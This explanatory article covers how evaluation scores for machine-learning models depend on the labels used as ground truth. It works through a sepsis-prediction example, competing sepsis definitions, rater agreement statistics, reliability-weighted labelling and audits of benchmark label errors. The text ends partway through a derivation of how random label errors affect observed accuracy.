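# Ground truth, external validity and fairness metrics in the evaluation of machine-learning models

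## What an evaluation score measures

A machine-learning model is a program that learns its rules from examples instead of having a programmer write them. For example, one model estimates a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from vital signs, and another answers exam questions. To evaluate a model, people run it on cases for which they already have answers and report how well its outputs match those answers. The result is often a single number, such as 89% accuracy. Hospitals, lenders, regulators and AI companies use such numbers to decide whether a model is good enough to use, and sometimes whether it treats groups of people differently.

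### Data, labels and the target

A developer usually splits a collection of cases into training data and test data. The model learns from the training data, and the evaluator then scores it on the test data. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), the international vocabulary standard for the field, specifies that the two sets share no cases. If they did, a model could score well by memorising answers.

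Each test case has a label, the answer recorded for it. For a sepsis model, the label might be a diagnosis code in the patient's chart; for a model that sits exams, it is the answer in the answer key. The labels that an evaluation treats as correct are its ground truth. The term comes from remote sensing, where it meant observations made at the surface to check what an aircraft or satellite had recorded. Woodhouse (2021), in *On 'ground' truth and why we should abandon the term*, traces it to military reconnaissance papers from 1964. Hoffer (1971), in *The Importance of "Ground Truth" Data in Remote Sensing*, reported that the term had fallen into disfavour, partly because collection errors sometimes made the "truth" false, and preferred "surface observations". Machine learning still uses the term, but the ISO/IEC standard includes a note that ground truth need not match the real-world value.

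The target is the fact an evaluator wants to know about a case, such as whether a patient is septic. The label is somebody's record of the answer, and it can differ from the target even when nobody has made a mistake. Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), in *Position*, describe a widely used dataset that sorts mushrooms into edible and poisonous. Its compilers put species of unknown edibility in the poisonous class, a sensible precaution for foragers, and the dataset no longer shows which species those were. If one of them is harmless, the evaluation counts a model's correct answer of "edible" as an error. Other evaluations use a proxy label, a recorded quantity that stands in for the target, such as health spending in place of illness.

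### The two-by-two table

Suppose a hospital tests a sepsis model on 1,000 patients. The charts record sepsis in 100 of them, so the base rate, the share of cases that are positive, is 10%. The model gives each patient a risk score between 0 and 1 and flags those who score above a threshold the hospital chooses. Sorting the patients by their chart label and by whether the model flagged them gives four counts.

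| | Label: septic | Label: not septic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model flags | 80 (true positives, TP) | 90 (false positives, FP) | 170 |
| Model does not flag | 20 (false negatives, FN) | 810 (true negatives, TN) | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The common metrics are all fractions of these counts.

| Metric | Meaning | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all cases where output and label match | (TP + TN) / all = 890 / 1,000 | 89% |
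| True positive rate (sensitivity, recall) | Share of positive cases that the model flags | TP / (TP + FN) = 80 / 100 | 80% |
| False positive rate | Share of negative cases that the model flags | FP / (FP + TN) = 90 / 900 | 10% |
| Specificity | One minus the false positive rate | TN / (FP + TN) = 810 / 900 | 90% |
| Positive predictive value (precision) | Share of flagged cases that are positive | TP / (TP + FP) = 80 / 170 | 47% |

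Accuracy is the easiest of these metrics to misread. A model that never flagged anyone would match the label for all 900 negative patients and reach 90%, one percentage point more than the model in the table, while finding no sepsis. Accuracy also does not distinguish false positives from false negatives, as Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues (2022) point out in *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice*. A nurse who checks on a healthy patient loses a few minutes, whereas a missed case of sepsis can be fatal. The other metrics separate the two errors, but positive predictive value leaves out the 20 missed patients and the true positive rate leaves out the 90 false alarms, so evaluators normally report them in pairs.

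Positive predictive value also depends heavily on the base rate. With base rate p, true positive rate TPR and false positive rate FPR,

PPV = (TPR × p) / (TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p)).

At a base rate of 10%, this gives the 47% in the table. If the same model is used on a ward where only 2% of patients have sepsis, and its true positive rate stays at 80% and its false positive rate at 10%, it produces 16 correct flags and 98 false ones per 1,000 patients. The positive predictive value drops to 14%, so about six in seven alarms are false, even though the model hasn't changed.

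### Ranking and calibration

Every number in the table was calculated at one threshold. If the hospital lowers it, the model catches more sepsis and raises more false alarms. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarises performance across all thresholds. It is the chance that the model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. If two septic patients score 0.9 and 0.4, and three non-septic patients score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, there are six pairs of one septic and one non-septic patient. The septic patient scores higher in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 on average and a perfect ranking gives 1.

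AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score would leave it the same, but the change would matter a great deal to a doctor who reads 0.3 as a 30% risk. Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. If a well-calibrated model assigns a 30% risk to 200 patients, about 60 of them turn out to be positive. Neither good calibration nor a high AUROC guarantees the other. A model that assigned a 10% risk to all 1,000 patients in the example would be calibrated, since 10% of them are positive, but its AUROC would be 0.5 because every patient would have the same score.

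### Agreement with labels

All of these calculations use the labels recorded in the charts, not the target itself. The columns of the two-by-two table sort patients by those labels, AUROC forms its pairs from the same sorting, and the "observed frequency" in calibration is the frequency of positive labels. Errors in the charts can therefore change every metric even when the model's outputs stay the same.

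Two hypothetical faults in the charts show how far an evaluation score can be from the model's real accuracy. In one, 30 of the 90 patients counted as false positives really had sepsis, but the doctors failed to record it. In the other, the model and the doctors both missed 40 septic patients, who are counted among the 810 true negatives.

| | Accuracy | True positive rate | False positive rate | Positive predictive value |
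|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scored against the charts | 89% | 80% | 10% | 47% |
| True values if 30 flagged patients had unrecorded sepsis | 92% | 85% | 7% | 65% |
| True values if model and charts both missed 40 patients | 85% | 57% | 10% | 47% |

The evaluator, who has only the charts, sees the top row in each case. Depending on where the errors are, the score can make the model look worse than it is or much better.

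A diagnostic test with a yes-or-no result produces the same table, so medical regulators faced this problem long before machine learning reached hospitals. The FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) reserves the terms "sensitivity" and "specificity" for comparisons with a reference standard, the best available method for establishing whether a patient has the condition. Because "two tests could agree and both be wrong," the agency recommends the terms "positive percent agreement" and "negative percent agreement" when a manufacturer compares a new test with something other than a reference standard, even though the arithmetic is the same.

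A larger test set reduces sampling error but not systematic error in the labels. With 100 positive patients, a true positive rate of 80% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 71% to 87%, because the result depends on which patients happened to be sampled. With 1,000 positive patients, the interval narrows to about 77% to 82%. But if the charts systematically miss some kinds of sepsis, the extra patients' labels have the same fault, and the evaluator gets a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity. The FDA guidance states that simply adding subjects does nothing to reduce bias.

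A few checks need no labels. An evaluator can run the same cases through a model twice and count how often the output changes. For a yes-or-no question, this gives a minimum error rate. When two runs disagree about a patient, one of them must be wrong, so if 4% of outputs change, the two runs are wrong at least 2% of the time on average. The evaluator can also change a detail that should be irrelevant, such as the patient's record number, and see whether the output changes. Anyone with the outputs can compare selection rates, the share of each group that the model flags. These checks are easy to run, but none can establish that a model is any good. A model that never flags anyone passes them all, because its output never changes and it selects 0% of every group.

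### From the score to a conclusion

An evaluation score for a sepsis model measures how well the model matches a set of charts. People usually want to know whether it detects sepsis, whether it will do so in their own hospital, and whether it is fair to their patients. Drawing those conclusions from the score takes up to three inferences, each of which can fail on its own: from agreement with labels to being right, from the test data to the place of use, and from a difference between groups to a judgement about bias.

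Treating agreement as correctness is reasonable when the labels come from a method much more reliable than the model, such as a laboratory culture used to check a quick bedside test. It is less reasonable when the labels come from routine work. *Evaluation Sovereignty in Metadata-Driven Classification* (2026) argues that when labels come from simple rules or the habits of human indexers, a metric may reflect consistency with the labelling process more than predictive validity. Agreement also becomes weaker evidence of correctness as models improve. If 5% of the labels are wrong, a perfect model scores 95%, and any model that scores higher must be reproducing some of the errors. *Approaching Peak Ground Truth* (2023) uses "peak ground truth" for the point beyond which a closer match with the labels goes with worse real-world performance. An evaluator cannot locate that point from the score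 alone, because the score keeps rising as the model passes it.

External validity is the extent to which a result found on test data holds for other people, places, times and uses. Internal validity is the soundness of the result within the test itself. In *Are We Learning Yet?*, Liao, Taori and colleagues (2021) apply this distinction to machine learning. They say a test fails internally if, for example, copies of the test cases are in the training data, the input gives the answer away (a bank account number, in a model meant to predict who has an account), the test set is too small to separate two models, or there are plain label errors. In an external failure, the measurement is sound for the test data but does not carry over to the wider task. For example, the sepsis model may detect 80% of cases at the hospital that tested it but far fewer at one with younger patients and different monitors.

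A result needs internal validity to be useful in other settings, but internal validity does not guarantee that it will hold there. For high external validity, the FDA guidance recommends testing the final version of a device with several users of varying expertise and across the expected range of operating conditions, as well as on the right sort of patients. Much machine-learning research has a different aim. Hutchinson and colleagues distinguish evaluations of a learner, which compare methods of building models, from evaluations of an application, which try to predict what will happen when a model is used alongside people and other systems. A test designed to rank learning methods can do so well and still be a poor predictor of what will happen when a hospital uses a model.

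Comparing groups requires a separate inference. Suppose that 600 of the 1,000 patients belong to group A and 400 to group B, and that the model flags 120 patients in group A and 50 in group B, giving selection rates of 20% and 12.5%. If sepsis is more common in group A, a good model might produce this gap. If sepsis is equally common in both groups, the model may be raising needless alarms in group A or missing sick patients in group B. The selection rates are consistent with all of these explanations. Equal rates would be no more conclusive. If the model flagged 17% of each group but sepsis were twice as common in group B, it could be missing many of the sick patients in that group.

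Specialists in educational testing have debated for decades whether a difference in scores between groups shows that a test is biased. *Misconceptions about Group Differences in Average Test Scores* (2025), from NCME, a professional body for educational measurement, cites the field's 2014 joint standards, under which such a difference should prompt closer scrutiny for bias but does not in itself show that a test is biased or unfair. For a machine-learning model, closer scrutiny usually means computing fairness metrics, which compare the model's outputs or error rates between groups. Metrics based on error rates depend on the accuracy of the labels. If doctors overlook sepsis more often in group B, the patients they miss are labelled negative, and each one the model fails to flag counts as a correct answer. Even with perfect labels, deciding which differences are unjust requires a moral and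 legal judgment that cannot be derived from the metrics.

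## Choosing what the label stands for and who assigns it

An evaluator's first job is to write down the target. "Does this patient have sepsis?" is too vague because it doesn't specify the time period or how the answer will be used. A hospital that wants to give antibiotics earlier needs to know whether a patient will become septic in the next few hours without intervention. A health department that compiles yearly statistics needs to know whether the patient had sepsis at any point in the stay. The evaluator then lists the labels that could represent the target, such as a billing code, criteria computed from the medical record, the treating doctor's opinion, a panel's verdict or death in hospital, and works out how each could differ from it.

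In practice, data scientists choose labels partly for convenience. *Measurement as Bricolage* (Guerdan, 2025) reports interviews with fifteen data scientists in education and health care about how they turned vague ideas, such as a patient's "healthcare need", into something a model could predict. They worked with the data they had and weighed five criteria: validity, simplicity, predictability, portability and the resources a label would require. When a candidate label failed one criterion, for example because no model could predict it well, they replaced it or combined several outcomes into one.

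Choosing labels for their predictability is sensible for a developer but risky for an evaluator, because it favours labels on which the model will score well. Högberg and colleagues describe a team that trained a model to sort the surface of Mars into 14 terrain types and got 74% accuracy. The team then regrouped the same pixels into five coarser classes, trained a new model and got 92%. Whether that was an improvement depends on whether the people choosing a rover's landing site need the distinctions that the regrouping removed.

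### How a proxy label can fail

In *Ground(less) Truth*, Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023) describe five ways a proxy label can mislead when a model supports a decision. Which of these can occur depends largely on whether the decision can change the outcome. Guessing a meal's nutritional content does not change it, so a label for it can suffer only from measurement error. Whether a patient's organs fail depends partly on the treatment the patient gets, so the other four problems can also occur.

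| Problem | How it arises | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome measurement error | The label differs systematically from the target | Courts record re-arrests, which are not the same as new crimes |
| Intervention effects | A past decision changed the outcome | A tutor helps a struggling student, and the records show a pass |
| Selective labels | An outcome exists only for cases that an earlier decision let through | Re-arrest before trial is observable only for defendants whom a judge released |
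| Selection bias | Past decision-makers treated some kinds of people differently, so the records over- or under-represent them | Judges seldom released members of one group, so few outcomes exist for it |
| Confounding | Something missing from the data influenced both the decision and the outcome | A doctor treated a patient at once because the patient looked very ill, which the chart does not mention |

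Intervention effects can make a good model look bad. Suppose again that a hospital has 1,000 patients, 100 of whom will become septic unless someone treats them. The model flags 80 of these 100 and 90 other patients, so its positive predictive value is 47% (80 of 170). Suppose also that doctors, working without the model, treat 40 of the 100 in time, so their charts never record sepsis. If the model flagged 32 of those 40, the evaluator counts 32 correct warnings as false alarms. The positive predictive value drops to 28% (48 of 170), although the model's warnings are the same.

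An evaluator cannot directly measure the gap between a proxy and the target, because nobody has recorded the target. Guerdan and colleagues recommend several kinds of indirect evidence. One is to train a model on one label and score it against others that experts also consider reasonable. For example, a child welfare agency may record confirmed allegations, repeat referrals, foster placements and hospital stays. If a model predicts one of these well and the rest badly, it may have learned something specific to that label. A sensitivity analysis calculates how much label error would overturn a conclusion. Researchers can also insert known errors into artificial data and test whether a method still works, but the result depends on how well they guess what real errors look like.

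The easiest check is a thought experiment that Chouldechova and colleagues named the Oracle Test. The evaluator imagines a model that predicts the label perfectly and asks what concerns remain. For example, a model that perfectly predicted health spending would still miss people who are ill but get little care, and one that perfectly predicted billing codes for sepsis would reproduce every habit of the hospital's coders.

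### One sepsis model and three definitions

Hospitals in the United States use at least three official definitions of sepsis that a computer can apply to medical records. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) scored one model against all three. The model was the second version of a widely used product from Epic, which makes health record software. The researchers trained it on about 250,000 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals in the northeastern United States, with Sepsis-3 as the label, then ran it on 198,494 new encounters in 2024. It produced a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. Staff could not see the scores, so the scores did not affect treatment.

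| | Sepsis-3 | SEP-1 | ASE (Adult Sepsis Event) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main use | Research and building models | Reporting hospital quality | Public health surveillance |
| What sets the onset time | Blood culture or antibiotics | Two or more signs of body-wide inflammation, with organ dysfunction | Blood culture, antibiotics and organ dysfunction |
| Septic encounters | 5,832 (2.9%) | 2,366 (1.2%) | 3,881 (2.0%) |
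| AUROC | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| AUPRC | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| AUPRC divided by incidence | 8 | 13 | 6 |

AUPRC is the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots positive predictive value (precision) against the true positive rate (recall) as the threshold moves. It is roughly the average positive predictive value over all levels of recall. Random scores would give an AUPRC about equal to the base rate, but an AUROC of 0.5 at any base rate.

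This difference in incidence explains why the model has its highest AUROC under SEP-1 but its highest AUPRC under Sepsis-3. Precision depends on the base rate, and AUROC does not. At a threshold of 9, the model caught 82.4% of Sepsis-3 cases with a false positive rate of 19.3%, and 11.4% of its flags were correct. With the same two rates and SEP-1's incidence of 1.2%, the formula from the previous section gives a precision of about 5%. A model could therefore separate the sick from the well equally well under both definitions and still have less than half the precision under SEP-1. Dividing AUPRC by incidence roughly corrects for this, and SEP-1 then ranks first again.

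According to the paper's summary, performance was highest for Sepsis-3. This is true for AUPRC and calibration (the average calibration error was 0.05, against 0.07 for SEP-1 and 0.06 for ASE), but not for AUROC. A hospital worried about false alarms would care most about precision, while a researcher comparing how well two models rank patients would look at AUROC. Neither metric can show which definition is closest to the target, and a high score under Sepsis-3 is partly to be expected from a model trained on Sepsis-3 labels.

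The definitions pick out different patients. Among 135,163 emergency visits that ended without admission, 374 met Sepsis-3, 44 met SEP-1 and 6 met ASE. ASE is meant for patients on sustained antibiotics, which people who go home the same day rarely receive in hospital. Dutta and colleagues note that, judged against a review of medical records, the infection criteria in Sepsis-3 tend to catch more real infections than those in ASE but also flag more false ones. Both definitions also require a doctor to have acted, so if nobody suspects an infection, there is no culture or antibiotic and the patient is classed as negative.

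A label can also identify the right patient but give the wrong onset time. The survey *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* presented eight real cases to 153 clinicians at three medical centres. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset time. In the Mass General Brigham study, the model reached the threshold of 9 a median of 3.4 hours before onset. The two studies had different patients, and a written case is easier to judge than a patient on a busy ward, but the comparison suggests that many warnings counted as early would arrive after a clinician would have wanted to start antibiotics.

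### Predictions made before the first lactate order

A model that reads medical records may pick up on what doctors already think, for example from an order for a blood culture. In the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), the computer scientist Jenna Wiens suspected that some of the data used by Epic's earlier model encoded clinicians' suspicion of sepsis. When Wiens and colleagues counted only the predictions that model made before treatment began, its AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, no better than guessing.

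Dutta and colleagues ran the same kind of check on the newer model. Under the Sepsis-3 definition, dropping predictions made after the first order for blood cultures, or after the first order for intravenous antibiotics, did not lower the AUROC. Dropping those made after the first order for lactate, a blood test that doctors use when they suspect sepsis, lowered the AUROC from 0.89 to 0.75 but raised the AUPRC from 0.24 to 0.38.

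The paper gives no cause for this. The rise in AUPRC alongside a fall in AUROC suggests that the mix of patients changed, since merely losing useful information should have lowered both. Doctors order lactate mostly for people who look ill, so an analysis built around that order probably contains fewer patients with sprained ankles and other plainly non-septic complaints. Losing those easy comparisons lowers the AUROC, and a larger share of septic patients raises the precision. In the full study, the model performed almost the same on patients whom triage nurses put in the most urgent category, with an AUROC of 0.74 and an AUPRC of 0.34. Of those patients, 18.2% had sepsis under Sepsis-3.

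The researchers describe this effect, which they call risk compression, when they compare parts of the hospital. For sepsis within eight hours, the AUROC was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care, where nearly everyone is at high risk. Some loss of clues may still have contributed to the lactate result. In their discussion, the researchers report no significant degradation before clinical recognition, which is hard to reconcile with a fall of 0.14. An evaluator who filters predictions in this way should report how many patients remain and what share of them are positive, or readers cannot tell a weaker model from a harder set of patients.

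### Who assigns the label

Once the evaluator has settled on a definition, somebody or something has to apply it to each case.

| Source of the label | Advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Single expert | Quick and cheap | The expert's mistakes and habits go straight into the score |
| Majority vote | Individual slips tend to cancel out | Mistakes that most raters share survive, and a better-informed minority loses |
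| Adjudicated panel, whose members label separately and then settle disagreements | Members have to give reasons, which exposes slips | Slow and expensive, and a senior member can sway the rest |
| Later outcome, such as a biopsy or a year of follow-up | Does not rest on an opinion formed at the time | Comes late, is missing for some cases and may reflect treatment |
| Automatic test, such as a laboratory assay or a rule applied to records | The same input gives the same label, on any number of cases | The rule applies even where it misses the target |

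The labels for a cancer model can come from biopsies, the diagnoses in patients' charts or a panel of experts. Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2023), in *The No. 1 Question to Ask When Evaluating AI Tools*, point out that a biopsy gives an outside check but most patients never have one, while chart diagnoses are easy to get and an expert panel takes time and money. They advise buyers to find out how experts in the field check one another's decisions and to compare the developer's labels with that standard. They treat a developer's reluctance to discuss the labels as a serious warning sign.

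It also matters whether the test labels come from the same process as the training labels. *Evaluation Sovereignty in Metadata-Driven Classification* evaluates models that assign subject categories to scientific documents. For fine-grained categories, the models reached a micro-F1 of about 0.54 on labels from the routine indexing system but about 0.03 on independently verified labels. Micro-F1 pools the counts for all categories and combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1. Ranking metrics fell less, so the models had learned something about the documents, and part of the drop in F1 may come from the threshold for assigning a category. Even so, anyone who saw only the 0.54 would have badly misjudged how often the assigned categories were right.

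### Measuring agreement between raters

Two raters can agree often by luck, especially when positive cases are rare. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If p<sub>o</sub> is the observed share of cases on which they agree and p<sub>e</sub> the share expected by chance, then

κ = (p<sub>o</sub> − p<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − p<sub>e</sub>).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Suppose two doctors each call 10% of patients septic and agree on 90% of all patients. If they assigned labels at random at these rates, both would say "septic" for 0.10 × 0.10 = 1% of patients and "not septic" for 0.90 × 0.90 = 81%, so the agreement expected by chance, p<sub>e</sub>, is 0.82. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / 0.18 = 0.44. Out of 100 patients, the doctors agree that 5 are septic and 85 are not, and each calls another 5 septic that the other does not. Kappa is so low because they agree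 on only 5 of the 15 patients that either considers septic.

The international study *Discordant identification of pediatric severe sepsis by research and clinical definitions* compared physicians' diagnoses with formal criteria for 6,925 children in intensive care. Physicians diagnosed severe sepsis in 438 children, 569 met the criteria, and 301 were in both groups. Agreement was 94% across all the children (kappa 0.57) but 43% among the 706 in at least one group. Among those 706, agreement ranged from 31% in North America to 85% in South America, so scoring a model against physicians' diagnoses in one region and against the criteria in another would mean using quite different labels.

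Fleiss' kappa is a related statistic for more than two raters. Rhee, Kadri and colleagues (2016) used it when they gave intensive care doctors five written cases to classify, and they reached the conclusion in their paper's title, *Diagnosing sepsis is subjective and highly variable*.

Kappa depends on the base rate as well as on the raters. If the two doctors had each called half the patients septic and still agreed on 90%, kappa would have been 0.80. This makes values from different populations hard to compare, so an evaluator should also publish the underlying counts. Kappa measures only agreement, so a high value does not show that the raters are right.

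### Weighting raters by reliability

A majority vote gives a careful specialist and a careless novice the same weight. The Dawid–Skene method, which the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published in 1979, estimates how reliable each rater is and what the true labels are at the same time, without an answer key. For yes-or-no labels it works like this:

1. Take the majority vote as a provisional label for each case.
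2. Compare each rater with the provisional labels to estimate that rater's true positive rate and false positive rate. Estimate the base rate as well.
3. Use these rates to calculate the probability that each case is positive.
4. Repeat the second and third steps, using the new probabilities in place of the votes, until the numbers settle.

The third step weights the raters' answers using Bayes' rule. The odds that a case is positive start at p / (1 − p), where p is the base rate. Each "yes" multiplies the odds by that rater's TPR / FPR, and each "no" multiplies them by (1 − TPR) / (1 − FPR).

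Suppose 30% of patients are septic. Anna has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%, while Ben and Carla each have rates of 60% and 20%. Anna says a patient is septic and the other two disagree. The starting odds are 0.30 / 0.70 = 0.43. Anna's "yes" multiplies them by 18, and the two "no" answers multiply them by 0.5 each. The resulting odds are 1.93, a 66% probability that the patient is septic, whereas a majority vote would have labelled the patient negative.

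The method estimates who is right only from the pattern of agreement among raters, and it assumes that they make mistakes independently of one another. If Ben and Carla had learned the same bad habit while training at the same hospital, their agreement would look like reliability, and the method could rate Anna as less reliable even though she was correct. Later versions, such as GLAD (Generative model of Labels, Abilities, and Difficulties), also estimate how hard each case is, but all of these models assume that every case has one true label.

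### Error and legitimate disagreement

That assumption is reasonable for whether a tumour is malignant but less so for whether a remark is offensive. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, propose a statistical framework that allows for both situations. They write the answer that annotator i considers right for item j as

μ<sub>ij</sub> = μ<sub>j</sub> + δ<sub>ij</sub>,

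where μ<sub>j</sub> is the reading that people share and δ<sub>ij</sub> is the annotator's own stable departure from it. Three kinds of error then come between that answer and the label the annotator actually gives: the difficulty of the item, the annotator's lasting tendencies, and momentary lapses such as those due to fatigue. If one person finds "You're being ridiculous" offensive, another does not, and both say the same when they see it again, the difference belongs in δ. If someone who considers sarcasm offensive keeps failing to notice it, that is error.

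To tell these apart in real data, one needs to know whether people stand by their labels. Chew and colleagues used a dataset in which four annotators had judged whether the second sentence in each of 500 pairs followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and had written down their reasons. Two months later, the annotators reviewed all the labels and reasons without knowing whose they were.

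The odds of an error were about nine times as high for ambiguous items as for others when measured against the consensus label, but 0.68 times as high when measured against the annotators' own later verdicts. People who disagreed with the majority on an unclear sentence tended to find their reasoning sound when they saw it again. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers identified ambiguous items from the annotations themselves, which built in some link between ambiguity and disagreement.

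They conclude that this dataset is better described by individual truths than by a single shared one. Their own diagnostic only partly supports this. It splits the variance in whether reviewers accepted a label into parts. If truth is individual, the variance between annotators, or between annotator-reviewer pairs, should be large relative to the variance between items. The variance was 1.16 between reviewers and 0.94 between items, but only 0.23 between pairs and 0.02 between annotators. Reviewers clearly differed in strictness, but the items mattered nearly as much. With four people, none of the estimates for annotators can be very precise. The researchers also acknowledge that two annotators may agree consistently because they share a shortcut or the same training.

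If annotators disagree mainly because some items are hard, the evaluator can clarify the instructions or drop items that nobody can settle. If they consistently interpret the items differently, a single "correct" label hides those differences, and it is better to keep all the labels and report how closely the model matches their distribution or each group of annotators. Asking annotators to review their own labels after a delay takes little effort and helps to show which case applies. Both kinds of disagreement can occur with sepsis. If two doctors disagree about whether a patient has a bloodstream infection, one of them is wrong, but they may also disagree about how much suspicion justifies antibiotics simply because they weigh the risks differently.

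### Five tools in one hospital

Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf (2021), in *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?*, observed these problems in the radiology department of a large American hospital. Over 11 months in 2019, they followed 23 managers, most of whom also worked as radiologists, who were considering five AI tools. The developers of all five reported high accuracy, and the managers then tested each tool against labels from their own experts.

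| Tool | Reported performance (0 to 1) | Developer's labels | Hospital's labels | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain tumour outlines | 0.79 to 0.91, depending on the region | Outlines by one of four experts, revised by a neuroradiologist | One senior neuroradiologist | Went forward |
| Bone age from hand X-rays | 0.989 | Average of three paediatric radiologists | Average of two paediatric radiologists | Went forward |
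| Chest X-ray triage | 0.85 to 0.97, depending on the disease | Diagnoses by four radiologists | Consensus of two chest radiologists | Went forward |
| Mammogram reading | 0.93 | Biopsy within 120 days | One breast radiologist | Unclear |
| Breast ultrasound | 0.88 | Pathology or one-year follow-up | Mostly one radiologist, with pathology or three-month follow-up for some cases | Unclear |

None of the tools met expectations. One manager called the brain tumour tool's output "atrocious" because it included part of the scalp and missed important parts of the tumour. To find out why, the managers examined how people had made the labels. In the mammogram study, the readers had not looked at patients' earlier images, which radiologists always consult in practice. The managers then examined the labels they had made themselves and found that they could not agree on where a tumour's edge lay. "I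 have no idea how good we [experts] are," said a manager who was testing the bone age tool.

Three tools went forward anyway. The managers considered their existing way of measuring brain tumours so poor that even a flawed tool seemed an improvement, and bone age had no firm standard either. The chest tool would only change the order in which radiologists read the X-rays, so they could tolerate some false alarms. For the two breast cancer tools, an error could do more harm and nobody could show a clear benefit. Each decision depended on how much harm a mistake could do and what the tool would replace, neither of which could be determined from the accuracy score.

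The study's weakness is its own ground truth. The article gives no scores for the hospital's tests, so readers can't tell how far the tools fell short. For both breast cancer tools, the hospital's labels were also weaker than the developers', because most came from a single radiologist's opinion, while the developers had used biopsies or long follow-up. Some of the apparent failures may therefore have been the radiologist's errors. One manager said that when the mammogram tool and the radiologist disagreed, sometimes the tool was wrong and sometimes the radiologist was. The published accounts of this tool also differ. The 2021 paper lists biopsies as the tool's ground truth, while Lebovitz and colleagues wrote in 2023 of a mammogram tool whose developers relied on a panel of radiologists who each saw one image.

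### How firm a label is

Högberg and colleagues conclude from cases like these that people construct every ground truth by deciding what to observe, which instruments and categories to use, and whose word to accept, and that different decisions would have produced different labels. They apply this to direct measurement as well. One catalogue of fresh craters on Mars counted a crater as fresh only if an earlier image showed the same spot without it. A recent crater at a spot no one had photographed before the impact would have been labelled "not fresh", whatever it looked like.

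Some labels are more reliable than others. When a computer program checks a mathematical proof line by line, anyone can run it again and get the same result. Two clerks who look up whether a patient has died will rarely disagree, but physicians' diagnoses of severe sepsis in children agreed with formal criteria with a kappa of only 0.57. Högberg and colleagues answer the objection that experts can serve as neutral instruments by citing evidence that medical experts contradict each other and themselves. This is a good argument about radiologists, but it applies much less to proof checkers or death records.

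Even labels based on machine-checked proofs or recorded deaths depend on human choices. Someone has to translate the theorem into the checker's language, and the translation may not match what the mathematician meant. Someone also has to decide whether to count deaths in hospital or deaths within 30 days. These choices affect how close the label is to the target, which is separate from how reproducible it is. Lebovitz and colleagues suggest insurance claims and government payouts as a fairly objective measure of storm damage. Two people adding up the same claims should get the same total, but that total will understate the damage where few people have insurance. Death in hospital is likewise one of the most reproducible labels available, but it is a poor label for sepsis because most septic patients survive.

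When several labels are defensible, Högberg and colleagues recommend building more than one ground truth and scoring the model against each. In the test of the Epic model, AUROCs ranged from 0.85 to 0.94 across three definitions. Each 95% confidence interval was at most two points wide, so reporting only one definition would have left out most of the uncertainty.

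## Finding wrong labels and correcting the score for them

Some labels will be wrong, however carefully an evaluator chooses a labelling process. A doctor may tick the wrong box on a chart, or an exam writer may copy an answer into the wrong row of the key. The evaluator audits the labels by checking a sample, estimating the share that are wrong and working out how errors at that rate affect the score. Much of the recent evidence comes from benchmarks, which are shared test sets for comparing models.

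### Auditing a sample

An audit has five steps:

1. Draw a random sample from the whole test set, including cases that models got right.
2. Ask qualified people to label the sample again without seeing the original labels or any model's output.
3. Where the old and new labels differ, ask someone else to check the source and decide which is right, since the new label may be the wrong one.
4. Calculate the error rate and a confidence interval.
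5. If the rate is too high for the purpose, check the rest of the test set, repair or drop the faulty items, and release the result as a new version.

Suppose a test set has 5,000 cases and the auditors find 24 wrong labels in a random sample of 400. The estimated error rate is 6%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4% to 9%, so the whole set probably contains between 200 and 440 wrong labels. The estimate is low if the auditors repeat some of the original labellers' mistakes, because they then count those wrong labels as correct.

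Auditors should record what kind of fault they find, because a wrong recorded answer or a faulty grader is easy to repair, but an unclear question may have no correct answer. In *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), experts rechecked random samples of 100 questions from MMLU, a widely used benchmark of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. They separated unclear questions and answer options from errors in the recorded answer. Truong, in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, adds grading faults, such as a program that marks "4.00" wrong when the recorded answer is "4".

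The second step is harder to do properly than it looks. In *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?* (2026), a study of why AI agents fail at tasks, an AI assistant proposed a cause for each of 200 failures without seeing the original label. The researcher then reviewed the proposals, also without seeing the original labels, and accepted all 200. Because the researcher could see the assistant's proposals, the review may have added little to the assistant's judgement.

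When a faulty item has a clear correct answer, repairing it is usually better than dropping it. Difficult items tend to have more errors, so dropping the faulty ones can make the test easier. If only the answer key changes, the evaluator can regrade stored answers, but if the question changes too, every model has to answer it again. In both cases, scores from the old and new versions are not comparable, so evaluators should state the version when they publish a score.

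### What random errors do to a score

Let *a* be a model's true accuracy on a yes/no task and *e* the share of labels that are wrong. Suppose the errors are random, meaning that they are equally likely on cases the model gets right and cases it gets wrong. The model's answer then matches the label in two situations. Both are right in a share a(1 − e) of cases, and both are wrong in a share (1 − a)e, since on a yes/no task two wrong answers must be the same. Therefore

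observed accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e = e + a(1 − 2e).

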